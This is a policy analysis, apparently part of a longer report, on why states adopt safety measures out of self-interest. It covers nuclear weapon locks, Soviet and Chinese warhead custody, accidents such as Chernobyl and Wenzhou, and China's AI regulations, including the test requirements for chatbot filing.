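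General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained the military's objection to Holifield's committee in September 1962. He accepted locks where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he warned that communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, and that if an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops might be left with weapons they could not unlock. The country could be "disarmed in effect" by its own locks. The worry was reasonable, since Holifield's group had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the allied commander in Paris.

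Wiesner had answered part of this objection in May, arguing that the mechanism was simple, that it would not make the weapons less reliable, and that any channel that could carry an order to fire could also carry an unlocking code. The remaining disagreement was about who should decide. Lemnitzer wanted a commander who had lost contact with his superiors to be able to fight, but a president who wanted to make the decision himself would want to prevent that.

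Holifield's own committee had started the campaign for locks, but he agreed with Lemnitzer about American units. He thought locks on weapons "completely in our own hands" would cause needless delay. Both civilians and soldiers accepted a safeguard more easily when it protected against someone else's disloyalty.

Locks also became more useful as an older safeguard, civilian custody, disappeared. At first a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held American nuclear weapons. Custody passed to the armed forces in stages, ending in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Locks let the president withhold the codes from the officers who now guarded the weapons.

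### The dispute over eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman, the long-range missile the United States kept in underground silos. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 officials put off a decision until they had a feasibility study. The launch centres did have a coded panel, which the crew had to use to unlock a missile before it would accept a launch command. People have disputed ever since whether this worked as a lock.

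Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later a researcher at Princeton, said that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missile force, had set the code to eight zeros. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his original account. He wrote that SAC did this to get round the safeguard, because it worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might block a wartime order. Crews even had a checklist step to confirm that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. In 2014 the Air Force denied this, telling Congress that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman.

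Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. Under the manual in force in June 1973, crews were to keep the switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. Crews might have dialled a different number in a war, but the launch checklist in the same manual has no step for entering a code. The crew only had to turn a switch. A step for entering a code first appears in the March 1978 edition.

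The declassified 1977 history of Strategic Air Command (SAC) explains the change. SAC wanted to save money by having fewer missile crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one of the two officers in each launch centre sleep during a shift. This weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other around nuclear weapons. To compensate, SAC removed the unlocking code from the launch centres and arranged for higher headquarters to send it with a launch order. The history describes this as eliminating the centres' "independent launch capability".

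Whether the launch centres had an independent capability until 1977 matters more than what the digits were. If they did, their crews already had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, and Blair is right on the main point. Anyone who had counted coded panels in 1970 would have concluded that the United States had locked its missiles. The United States had adopted the locks, but SAC did not use them until it needed working locks for its own purpose, saving on staff. The U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* describes the later practice, in which Strategic Command and the National Security Agency supply the codes from outside.

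### Soviet custody

The Soviet Union relied at first on keeping warheads away from the people who would fire them. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the nuclear specialist Pavel Podvig writes that the weapons industry stored the first bombs and would release them to the armed forces only when necessary. In 1958 the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, a separate branch of the military, took over. Early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads, and the directorate's troops would bring these out of storage and fit them if ordered. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. Naval weapons were an exception, because a ship's crew took custody of them when it went to sea.

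A 1989 profile of the KGB, the Soviet security service, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a more political arrangement. Citing Western sources, it reports that the KGB held and transported the warheads until the late 1960s, and that it ran a strategic communications network independent of the military's. Outsiders knew little about such matters in 1989. Podvig's account of custody is probably better because it draws on a Russian history of the 12th Directorate, although the KGB may well have watched the custodians.

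Podvig attributes the earliest of these arrangements to engineering, because the first weapons were kept as components that only specialised crews could put together. But the separation continued after the military took charge of the weapons, so no missile commander had a usable weapon of his own. From the late 1960s, Soviet engineers designed a new command system that aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In peacetime the system could not physically carry out a launch order until the country's leadership had sent a preliminary command. This design is what one would expect from rulers who didn't trust a lone officer, but it is less clear that they feared a political plot more than a mistake or a breakdown of discipline.

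Fear of seizure alone does not explain which Soviet weapons had the most locks. Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert with thirty years' experience of nuclear systems, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the country's 15,000 battlefield weapons had fewer mechanical and electronic locks than its strategic ones, even though they were easier to move.

The coup of August 1991, in which plotters held President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest, tested the system against the danger that a ruling party would fear. Roald Sagdeyev, a former head of the Soviet space programme, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the military chief of staff could launch strategic weapons by combining two sets of codes, one held by Gorbachev and the other by the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, who had joined the plot. *Whose Nuclear Button*, in The Moscow Times, reports that the chief of staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, later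 claimed to have had complete control of the arsenal and to have shut the politicians out. He had a motive to say so, because reports conflicted over which side he had been on. If he was telling the truth, the system had failed to keep the generals under political control.

### Chinese custody

China's controls are more openly political. In 1967 the Party's Central Military Commission took direct control of the missile force's development, deployments and operations. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* notes that the missile force's chain of command bypassed the regional commanders who passed orders to the other services. The country was then in turmoil from the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies inside the Party and the state. The turmoil also delayed the communications needed to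 put the new rules into practice.

The commission also keeps the warheads under central control. Arms Control Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010) summarises a study by Mark Stokes, a specialist on the Chinese military. According to the summary, a separate system stores and handles the warheads in peacetime because of their political significance and the possible consequences of an accident or unauthorised use. On this account, central storage serves both regime control and accident avoidance. The timing of the 1967 rules suggests that loyalty was the more urgent concern, but this evidence is circumstantial.

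These arrangements are the closest precedent for safety that results from a regime's efforts to keep control. A party that keeps nuclear weapons away from disloyal officers also protects foreigners from those officers, whether or not it cares about foreigners. It helped that neither country's plans depended on firing within minutes. Podvig writes that Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, so they were not under pressure to use their missiles before losing them. Under such a strategy, a safeguard that delays launch puts a government at little disadvantage against its rivals. When the Soviet Union put more responsive missiles into silos in the second half of the 1960s, it also mounted the warheads on them and gave custody of the armed missiles to their crews. Preventing an unauthorized launch then depended more on codes and command procedures, because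 the warheads were no longer kept apart from the missiles.

### When does one nuclear power help another?

A state that has made its own weapons safer may also want its rival's to be safer, since a missile the rival launched without authorisation could hit its territory. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines why the United States helped some nuclear powers make their weapons safer but withheld that help from others.

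In the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links (PALs), the locks on American nuclear weapons. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on protecting warheads and nuclear material under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which ran from 1994 to 2005. They agreed in advance on what they could discuss, and shared procedures and general techniques instead of weapon designs. American and Chinese laboratories also held exchanges from 1994, but the United States did not share its locks with China. After 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but again withheld the advanced locks.

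In Ding's account, a competent engineer who hears that a weapon should need a code can design a basic lock without further help. Ding dates the first Soviet locks to the end of the 1960s, while Podvig says only that they came "much later" than the arrangements of the 1950s. A modern lock deep inside a warhead is harder to share because much of the knowledge needed to build one is tacit, meaning that experts have it from practice and can't fully write it down. A country that helps another build one may also have to learn something about the other's warhead or reveal something about its own. Scientists can manage this only if they have met often enough to trust each other and to know where the limits are. American scientists had that kind of relationship with Russian scientists by the mid-1990s, but they had less contact with Chinese and Pakistani scientists.

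Ding tests this against two other explanations. The first is that leaders who help an enemy's nuclear forces invite political attack at home, so help should go to friendlier states. But Washington told Moscow about PALs at one of the most hostile moments of the Cold War and refused to help China in the calmer 1990s. The second is the fear that help would reward countries for acquiring nuclear weapons or improve the weapons they had. This fits Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, better than China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state.

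The study interests people who plan exchanges on AI safety because of its argument about simple and complex technologies. That argument is persuasive, but the evidence is limited to a handful of cases in which the same country gave the help. Contact between scientists also depends on politics. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, took part in the later exchanges between the U.S. and China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he recalls that scientific cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s. Nuclear cooperation followed soon after, when China was a latecomer "eager to learn". The exchanges ended in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Politics may not have prevented the first conversation, but it stopped the relationship from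 reaching the stage at which, on Ding's theory, complex help becomes possible.

The pattern has since repeated. In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing, but strategic competition has derailed official cooperation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit. It and two Chinese bodies hosted an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026.

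The government receiving the technology also has to trust it. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch". A government that borrows the idea of a lock and builds its own does not have this worry, which is another reason simple ideas spread more easily between enemies than technology does.

### How far the precedent reaches

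Locks were an easy case because both the direct cost and the race cost, as defined in the worked example above, were low. They cost $23.4 million, and Wiesner judged that they did not make the weapons less reliable. The Joint Chiefs still resisted them, and SAC kept the unlocking codes in its launch centres until 1977. A safety measure that clearly weakened the force or delayed a new weapon by a year would have met much stronger opposition.

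Kennedy also needed no persuading that an unauthorised nuclear explosion would be a disaster. The United States had destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons, and members of Congress could visit an airbase and see who actually controlled the bombs. Officials disagreed about how likely misuse was and how locks would affect readiness, but they agreed that the harm was real. Governments can't rely on such agreement about the dangers of a technology that has not yet caused a catastrophe.

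A lock can also make a state more willing to deploy its weapons. The Kennedy administration had stopped sending weapons to the allies because it did not trust the controls. When it proposed to resume, it promised to give priority to locks, but Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told Holifield that the weapons would go out before the locks were installed, so the plan to add locks was enough to justify the deployment. SAC similarly used a better lock in 1977 to justify letting an officer sleep. Neither case shows that the locks reduced safety overall, but in both the government gave up some of the added safety by accepting a new risk.

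Locks keep subordinates from using nuclear weapons without authorization, but they don't block an order from whoever holds the codes. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the Soviet General Secretary could not, a limit that protected the rest of the leadership from him. A ruling group that wants to stay in power has good reason to limit its officers, and sometimes its leader, but much less reason to limit what it can do to its enemies.

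## Why did accidents change some dangerous technologies and not others?

Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off without permission. Governments more often act after a disaster has proved the danger, and some don't act even then. Between 1979 and 2011, the Soviet Union and China had deadly accidents with technologies that mattered to their power or prestige. Soviet reactors and China's airlines and high-speed trains became safer afterwards, but the Soviet germ weapons programme kept growing.

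### Soviet reactors after Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses water to remove heat and graphite to slow neutrons. Slow neutrons keep the chain reaction going. The water also absorbs some neutrons, but steam absorbs fewer, so when more water boiled, the reaction could speed up, produce more heat and boil still more water. In most Western reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so extra steam weakens the reaction.

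The shutdown system was faulty too. Operators stop a reactor by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, but most RBMK rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a rod was inserted from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and strengthened the reaction there. On the night of the accident, the crew ran a test at less than a third of the intended power, with almost all the rods raised. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, concludes that inserting the rods was probably decisive in the surge that destroyed the reactor.

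Soviet engineers had discovered this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none, and many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had also exposed weaknesses in the design, but Chernobyl's operators did not know its cause. Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for designing the reactors.

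The CIA's *The Soviet Nuclear Power Program After the Chernobyl' Accident* (1987) counts 31 early deaths, nearly 300 hospitalizations and about 135,000 evacuees. Belarus, Ukraine and the worst-affected parts of Russia reported more than 6,000 thyroid cancer cases between 1991 and 2005 among people exposed as children or adolescents, according to the UN Information Service.

Soviet engineers then changed every RBMK still operating. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, an industry guide, lists 80 to 90 extra neutron absorbers in each core, more highly enriched fuel to compensate for them, and redesigned control rods. The engineers cut the time needed to insert the rods from 18 seconds to 12, and added 24 emergency rods that act in under 2.5 seconds. They also stopped operators from bypassing the emergency systems while a reactor was running.

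The Soviet Union planned repairs to its Chernobyl-type reactors before it had fully admitted their design faults. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators. Yet their report promised more and longer control rods in the 21 similar reactors running or under construction, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. They did not acknowledge abroad until 1987 that inserting the old rods could increase the power.

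The CIA expected the repairs to reduce output at the other four RBMK plants by about 10% in 1987. It estimated that the capital cost of the accident, including the loss of at least three reactors and the improvements to the rest, equaled two or three years' investment in the nuclear industry. The Soviet government appears to have refused to build stronger containment around the existing reactors because this would have been difficult and expensive. RBMKs supplied 60% of the country's nuclear electricity, so the government paid for the repairs that let it keep them running.

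Seven RBMK reactors were still running at the end of 2025, all in Russia. In January 2026 the Russian regulator extended the licence of Leningrad 4 to 2030, which could take it to 50 years of operation (Kraev, 2026, *Russia Extends Leningrad-4 Nuclear Plant Operating Licence For Five Years*). The Leningrad plant meets more than 55% of the electricity demand of St Petersburg and the surrounding region (World Nuclear News, *Leningrad 4 given five-year life extension licence*). The World Nuclear Association expects the last RBMKs to close by the mid-2030s (*Russia*). Lithuania closed its two in 2004 and 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union.

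Foreign operators had their own reason to prevent another Chernobyl, because an accident anywhere could turn people in their countries against nuclear power. In May 1989 the companies and agencies that ran the world's commercial reactors met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members send teams of experts to review one another's plants. Many of its programmes copied those of an American industry body set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. The Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island at the time, but after Chernobyl its operators joined a scheme based largely on those lessons, although no treaty required them to.

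### Chinese airlines

In the second half of 1992, five crashes killed 310 people in China. According to the Los Angeles Times article *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety*, these deaths made up just over a fifth of the year's civilian air deaths worldwide, though China had a small share of the world's air travel. Pasztor (2007), in *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record*, blames pilot errors, unreliable maintenance and erratic government oversight.

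China's state-controlled newspapers quoted senior officials attacking the country's aviation regulator, and a vice-premier called its management "too lax". But fatal crashes continued until 2002, according to the Marron Institute at New York University, which attributes the later improvement to copying good foreign rules and putting them into practice. By 2007, Pasztor reported, Chinese airlines had a lower accident rate than American or European ones, even though their flying hours were often growing by more than 10% a year. China reported no airline crash with more than five deaths from 2010 until March 2022, according to One News Page's *China Eastern crash is rare disaster for state-run airlines*. The China Eastern crash that month killed all 132 people on board.

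Airlines had to pay for better training and maintenance, and strict rules can limit growth. An aviation specialist cited in *Flying high*, an article from the Beijing business school CKGSB, thinks the standards may now be too high and may restrict the number of flights.

Boeing, Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration all helped China make flying safer. The American writer James Fallows, quoted in China Daily's *The sky's the limit* (2012), explains that if airliners kept crashing, Chinese and foreign passengers would stop flying on them and Boeing would sell fewer aircraft. The United States also lost no military advantage by making Chinese passengers safer. But Boeing's interest dated from the crashes of the early 1990s, and the great improvement came about ten years later. Foreign help was probably not enough until China had a regulator determined to enforce the rules. Pasztor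 considers such a regulator as important as the foreign help.

### High-speed trains after Wenzhou

On 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near the eastern city of Wenzhou. Because of a design fault, the equipment showed the track as clear when a train was on it, and a second train ran into the first. Carriages fell from a viaduct, 40 people died, and more than 170 were injured.

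China's high-speed rail network was a prestige project, and the Ministry of Railways both ran the trains and regulated them. Liu Zhijun, the minister who had driven the network's expansion, lost his post in a corruption investigation in February 2011. His successor had already decided to cut the top speed from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour when two trains collided near Wenzhou that July. After the crash, the government also slowed trains on lines built for 250 kilometres an hour, suspended approval of new railway projects and ordered safety inspections. Its investigators blamed the signalling design and lax management, and named 54 officials as responsible. In 2013 the government abolished the ministry and separated the regulator from the company that ran the trains.

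The lower speeds made journeys longer, and the railway lost some of its advantage over airlines. Construction also slowed, although the ministry's heavy debts were part of the reason. Foreign companies had supplied much of the technology in the trains, but a Chinese institute had designed the faulty signalling and Chinese officials ran the investigation. The pressure for change came from within the country. Internet users shared pictures of diggers burying part of the wreck, and rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive after officials had ended the search. Censors told newspapers to limit their coverage, but by then millions of people had read about the crash online.

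In September 2017, trains between Beijing and Shanghai resumed running at 350 kilometres an hour. This shows that a government can treat even a costly precaution as temporary. It does not prove that the government had stopped caring about safety, since it had newer trains and several more years of experience. The network has had no collision as deadly since, although a landslide derailed a train in Guizhou province in 2022 and killed the driver.

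### Germ weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and limited American research to defence. No accident with germs forced the decision, though the deaths of thousands of sheep near a nerve gas testing ground in Utah the year before had made Congress more suspicious of such weapons. Officials doubted that germs would be much use in battle, because they act slowly and the wind can carry them the wrong way. Nuclear weapons could already deter a germ attack, and American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Giving up biological weapons therefore seemed to sacrifice almost no advantage over rivals. The United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

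The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made medicines. Some scientists in the programme believed the Americans were cheating too.

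In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, released anthrax spores into the air. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, said that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. At least 66 people died, most of whom had been in a narrow strip downwind. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

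Soviet authorities also vaccinated residents. According to Alibek, the government moved production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, a more remote site in Kazakhstan, and built a larger plant there. It spent years concealing the accident but did not give up the weapons.

Foreigners could not help because Moscow denied that there was a problem. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Party's chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been, and the United States later paid to dismantle the Stepnogorsk plant. Yeltsin also ordered an end to the programme, but the American government still doubts that Russia has fully ended it.

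Nixon's decision to end the US biological weapons programme passes the hardest of the four tests of self-interested adoption, which is whether a state keeps its measure when its rival relaxes. In 1980 the United States publicly questioned whether the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but it did not restart its own programme. The Soviet Union continued its programme despite US restraint.

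### What made the difference

| | Could the state hide the harm? | Who had a commercial reason to want safety? | Military value | How often did failures show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet reactors | Only for about two days | Electricity planners and reactor exporters | Low | Rarely, with warnings that few people heard |
| Chinese airlines | No | Airlines, Boeing and Airbus | Low | Several times in a bad year |
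| Chinese high-speed trains | No, despite censorship | The railway and train exporters | Low | One major crash |
| Soviet germ weapons | For 13 years | Nobody | High, in Soviet eyes | Rarely, and in secret |

Whether the government could deny an accident mattered more than how many people it killed. The Wenzhou train crash led to more change than the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, though it killed fewer people. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident on 28 April 1986, the same day a Swedish power station detected the fallout. After Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials falsely blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them because meat can carry anthrax.

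Secrecy also hides a fault from people who could correct it or avoid triggering it. The CIA wrote in 1987 that RBMK reactors had run for more than 80 reactor-years before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster "reliably and without serious incident". The IAEA's advisers later described two earlier accidents, at Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl itself in 1982. The record looked good partly because accidents were poorly reported. But secrecy towards foreigners does not always prevent repairs. Soviet engineers knew the control rods were flawed and fixed them while their government was still blaming the operators.

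Commercial incentives work best when customers can refuse the product. Chinese travellers could switch between planes and trains, but Soviet households could not choose a safer reactor. The Soviet government had its own incentive, though, because it wanted the electricity and hoped to export other types of reactor. The germ programme had no customers to lose.

Military value makes a state less willing to give up a technology and gives it a reason for secrecy. China's armed forces have also had fatal air crashes, but few details are available, as One News Page notes. Outsiders can see that Chinese airlines became safer, but they can't tell whether the air force did.

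Frequent failures help a regulator learn. An aviation authority can change its rules on pilot training and see within a few years whether accidents have fallen. But a reactor may run for decades with a serious fault, which makes it easy to believe that the conditions that would make the fault dangerous will never occur.

These conditions tend to occur together, so four cases can't show which matters most. The germ programme, for example, was secret, had military value and had no customers. If this pattern holds for AI, a service with millions of users should be easier to make safe through self-interest than a secret military system, even if both use the same model.

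### Does China's nuclear industry put growth first?

Chinese nuclear power has commercial customers, and a large release of radiation would be hard to hide, but the state also sees the industry as a source of national power. Christopher Ford, then an American assistant secretary of state, argued in *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* (2019) that this made the industry unsafe. He accused Chinese officials of putting expansion ahead of safety and said that regulators could not keep up, comparing their work to that of American regulators before Three Mile Island. He also said that the three state-owned nuclear companies cut corners in design and testing. His example was a subsidiary that rejected a recommended training programme, which would have helped qualify the Hualong-1, a Chinese reactor for sale abroad.

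Ford made these charges in a speech defending new limits on nuclear exports to China and urging other countries to be wary of Chinese suppliers. He gave few details that outsiders could check, and much of his case concerned theft and military use rather than accidents.

China's response to the Fukushima disaster in Japan is evidence against his argument. Within a week of the accident in March 2011, the government suspended approval of new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing ones. It resumed approvals in late 2012, but at first only for coastal sites and for designs that met stricter safety standards. China slowed a favoured industry after an accident in another country, which the Soviet Union had not done after Three Mile Island. In 2019 the Chinese government said that none of its power reactors had ever had an event rated 2 or higher on the seven-level international scale.

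That record is encouraging, but it depends on what operators report, and the Soviet record also looked good in 1985, the year before Chernobyl. A smaller incident gives some support to both the encouraging view and the doubts. In 2021 several fuel rods leaked inside a reactor at Taishan in southern China, which a Chinese company runs with the French utility EDF as a minority partner. The Chinese regulator said the leak was within permitted limits and no radiation had escaped. EDF said that under its rules in France it would have shut the reactor down to investigate. The Chinese operator kept it running for about another week before shutting it down.

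## Which domestic interests do China's AI rules serve?

China's generative AI services had more than 600 million registered users by the end of 2024, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). Users notice when a service fails, as airline passengers do, and they can complain online. The Party also has a reason to regulate chatbots that it never had for aircraft, because a chatbot can tell people things the Party doesn't want them to hear.

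In early December 2026 China still had no general AI law. Its rules for particular uses of AI rest on older laws about cybersecurity, data security and personal information, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains. The table shows the position in December 2026 and counts protecting users from fraud or psychological harm as accident avoidance.

| Rule | In force since | Who must comply | Main interest |
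|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Platforms that choose content for users | Regime control |
| Synthetic media | 10 January 2023 | Services that make or alter images, sound or video | Regime control, some accident avoidance |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services open to the public | Regime control |
| Labelling | 1 September 2025 | AI services and online platforms | Both |
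| National safety standard | 1 November 2025 | Generative AI services open to the public | Both |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments | 1 January 2026 | Network operators | Both |
| Companion chatbots | 15 July 2026 | Services that offer lasting emotional interaction, and app stores | Accident avoidance, some regime control |
| AI agents | No binding rules yet | Nobody so far | Mostly economic growth |

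### From news feeds to companions

China's first binding AI rules cover recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos and products each person sees. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace them to a fear that personalised feeds would push aside the top stories that officials had chosen. The rules require platforms to explain their algorithms, let users switch personalisation off and promote "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting content. Companies must also enter their algorithms in a registry. Through the registry, officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gained practice in dealing with AI developers and learned which information was useful and which demands were technically feasible.

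Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, followed in January 2023. They require services to label what they generate and check their users' real names. Public arguments had helped put both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on the agenda, and officials also learn what makes people angry when they censor the internet. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan recalls that a viral magazine story shaped the recommendation rules, and that debates about face-swapping apps first drew the Party's attention to deepfakes.

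The CAC's draft rules on generative AI, published in April 2023, would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Chinese scholars proposed specific changes, companies including the search firm Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules included many of the suggestions. The final version requires lawful training data, content moderation and a way for users to complain.

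The labelling rules of 2025 gave a vague duty specific technical requirements. Services must add a visible or audible label, such as a watermark or a spoken notice, and a hidden identifier in the file's metadata that platforms can detect, according to China Economic Review's *China enforces AI content labelling rules*. State media present the rules as protection against deception. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who posted an AI-generated video of his "new Maybach" and then got calls from "old friends" who wanted loans. Singer and Sheehan put more weight on control, and see the labels as part of a wider effort to centralise the state's power over AI outputs and data. The two motives are hard to separate because a label that warns viewers also helps censors trace a video.

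The Cybersecurity Law amendments add the first mention of AI to China's national cybersecurity legislation. They commit the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring, but they set no specific test for developers to pass. They also raise the maximum fine for the most serious violations, including failure to stop banned information from spreading, to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). In March 2026 regulators also required ethics committees for AI work that might pose ethical risks, and expert review of some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

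The rules on companion chatbots go furthest beyond political concerns. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide from the American law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that they apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to offer lasting emotional interaction. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other companion service. If users show signs of dependence, the provider must remind them that they are talking to an AI and tell them every two hours how long they have been talking. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers also may not manipulate users emotionally or make it hard to leave a conversation.

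The same rules repeat the usual political bans, including one on "historical nihilism", which in practice means rejecting the Party's version of history. But censorship alone doesn't explain why the rules limit how long lonely people can talk to a chatbot.

China has so far issued guidance for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In May 2026 the CAC and two economic bodies published what Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls implementation guidelines. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as high-level groundwork that speeds up development and strengthens security together. A national standard that followed in June gives agents "digital ID cards" so that they can connect to one another. The standard aims to cut costs and improve security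 so that more businesses will use agents, according to Cao's *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (2026).

In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a voluntary convention, led by a state research institute, on AI agents. Four of the eight commitments listed in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) concern connecting agents and spreading their use.

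A general AI law may follow. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. By November officials were also planning safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, but the press reports summarised in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) gave neither the text of the standards nor a timetable.

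### How a chatbot reaches the public

China's filing duty applies to AI services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning those that could shape what people think or bring them together to act. If a Beijing company offers a general-purpose chatbot by connecting its app to a model that another company has already filed, it only registers the app with the local cyberspace office, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* explains. If it trains or adapts a model itself, it needs a full filing. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counts 201 filed models in the city. Companies built 92 of these themselves and adapted the other 109 from models already on file.

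The company prepares by following *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The "GB/T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, means the standard is recommended. But it was written to support filing and testing, so a company that ignores it risks being denied approval.

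The company starts with the training data. It samples each source before collecting from it and rejects any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content. It samples again after collection and filters everything before training. Assessors then review at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then checks a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.

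The company also builds a list of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords and updates it every week. It writes at least 2,000 test questions designed to draw out bad answers, in every language and medium the chatbot supports, and updates them every month. People then mark the model's raw answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software marks another 1,000 or more. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of 31 listed risks.

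Two further sets of at least 500 questions each test when the chatbot declines to answer. One contains questions it should refuse. Assessors try at least 300 of these, and it must refuse at least 95%. The other contains questions it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. This second set includes questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so to pass, a chatbot has to discuss the system in acceptable terms rather than refuse every question about politics.

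The company then files its algorithm with the CAC's central office and its generative AI service with the provincial office, as Yin, Deng and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The CAC's specialised teams have also run their own audits, which Singer and Sheehan say concentrated on answers to politically sensitive questions. In February 2026 Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

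Once the chatbot is public, the company must display the model's name and filing number, employ enough people to monitor it, and suspend users who repeatedly enter banned material. The company must also retest the chatbot after any important update.

### What the 31 risks cover

| Subject | Number of risks | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and public order | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination and personal rights | 16 | 590 |
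| Commerce | 5 | 100 |
| Accuracy and usefulness | 2 | 40 |
| Technical security | 0 | 0 |

All eight political and public-order risks in the standard are listed under "socialist core values". Three concern harm to the state itself: subversion, harm to national security or the country's image, and separatism. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods, which many democracies also restrict. Another nine concern discrimination, for example by sex, age or region, and seven concern personal rights such as privacy and reputation. The commercial risks include copyright infringement and disclosure of trade secrets.

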